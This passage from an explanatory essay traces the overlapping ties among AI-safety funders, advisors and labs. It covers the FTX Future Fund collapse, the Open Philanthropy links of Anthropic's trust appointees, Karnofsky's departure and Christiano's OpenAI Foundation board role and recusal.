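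Beckstead's first move, to the Future Fund, was the riskiest. The fund gave away the money of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Ahmed and colleagues credited it with helping to bring the community's ideas into the mainstream in 2022. The fund collapsed with the exchange that year, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Nothing suggests that Beckstead knew of the fraud. The community had trusted a donor who shared its values, and Campos and Schiff cited the scandal as an example of the danger of depending on a few wealthy backers.

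Being known and believed early also brought the advisors benefits other than grants. When Anthropic chose the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had the power to elect some of the company's directors, a forum user listed their connections to Open Philanthropy. Christiano was its longtime advisor, and Jason Matheny had founded the Georgetown centre with its money. Zach Robinson had been its chief of staff, Neil Buddy Shah had been managing director of GiveWell, and Kanika Bahl ran a charity that had received more than $100 million from it. Any one of them could have been an excellent choice, but the fact that all five had such connections suggests that Anthropic looked for trustworthy outsiders among people its founders already had reason to trust, as Open Philanthropy had done in 2015.

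In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky explained that he was leaving Open Philanthropy because he no longer did much grantmaking, and because people might still think he controlled its funding while he was married to the president of a major AI company. He also said he wanted to work with people outside his existing networks. He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being. When a reader asked whether his wife would sell her shares, he answered that it was her decision, and that he could not claim to be impartial even if she did. He joined his wife's company the following year.

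Christiano now has a formal version of the role Karnofsky took on in 2017. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. It cited his independence. He has criticised the industry's safeguards, but he also led a team at OpenAI for four years. He remains a senior advisor at the US government centre that tests AI models, where he has agreed to recuse himself from everything concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This rule is much stricter than any Open Philanthropy announced in 2017. It also means the centre can no longer use one of the field's most experienced researchers for its main technical task.
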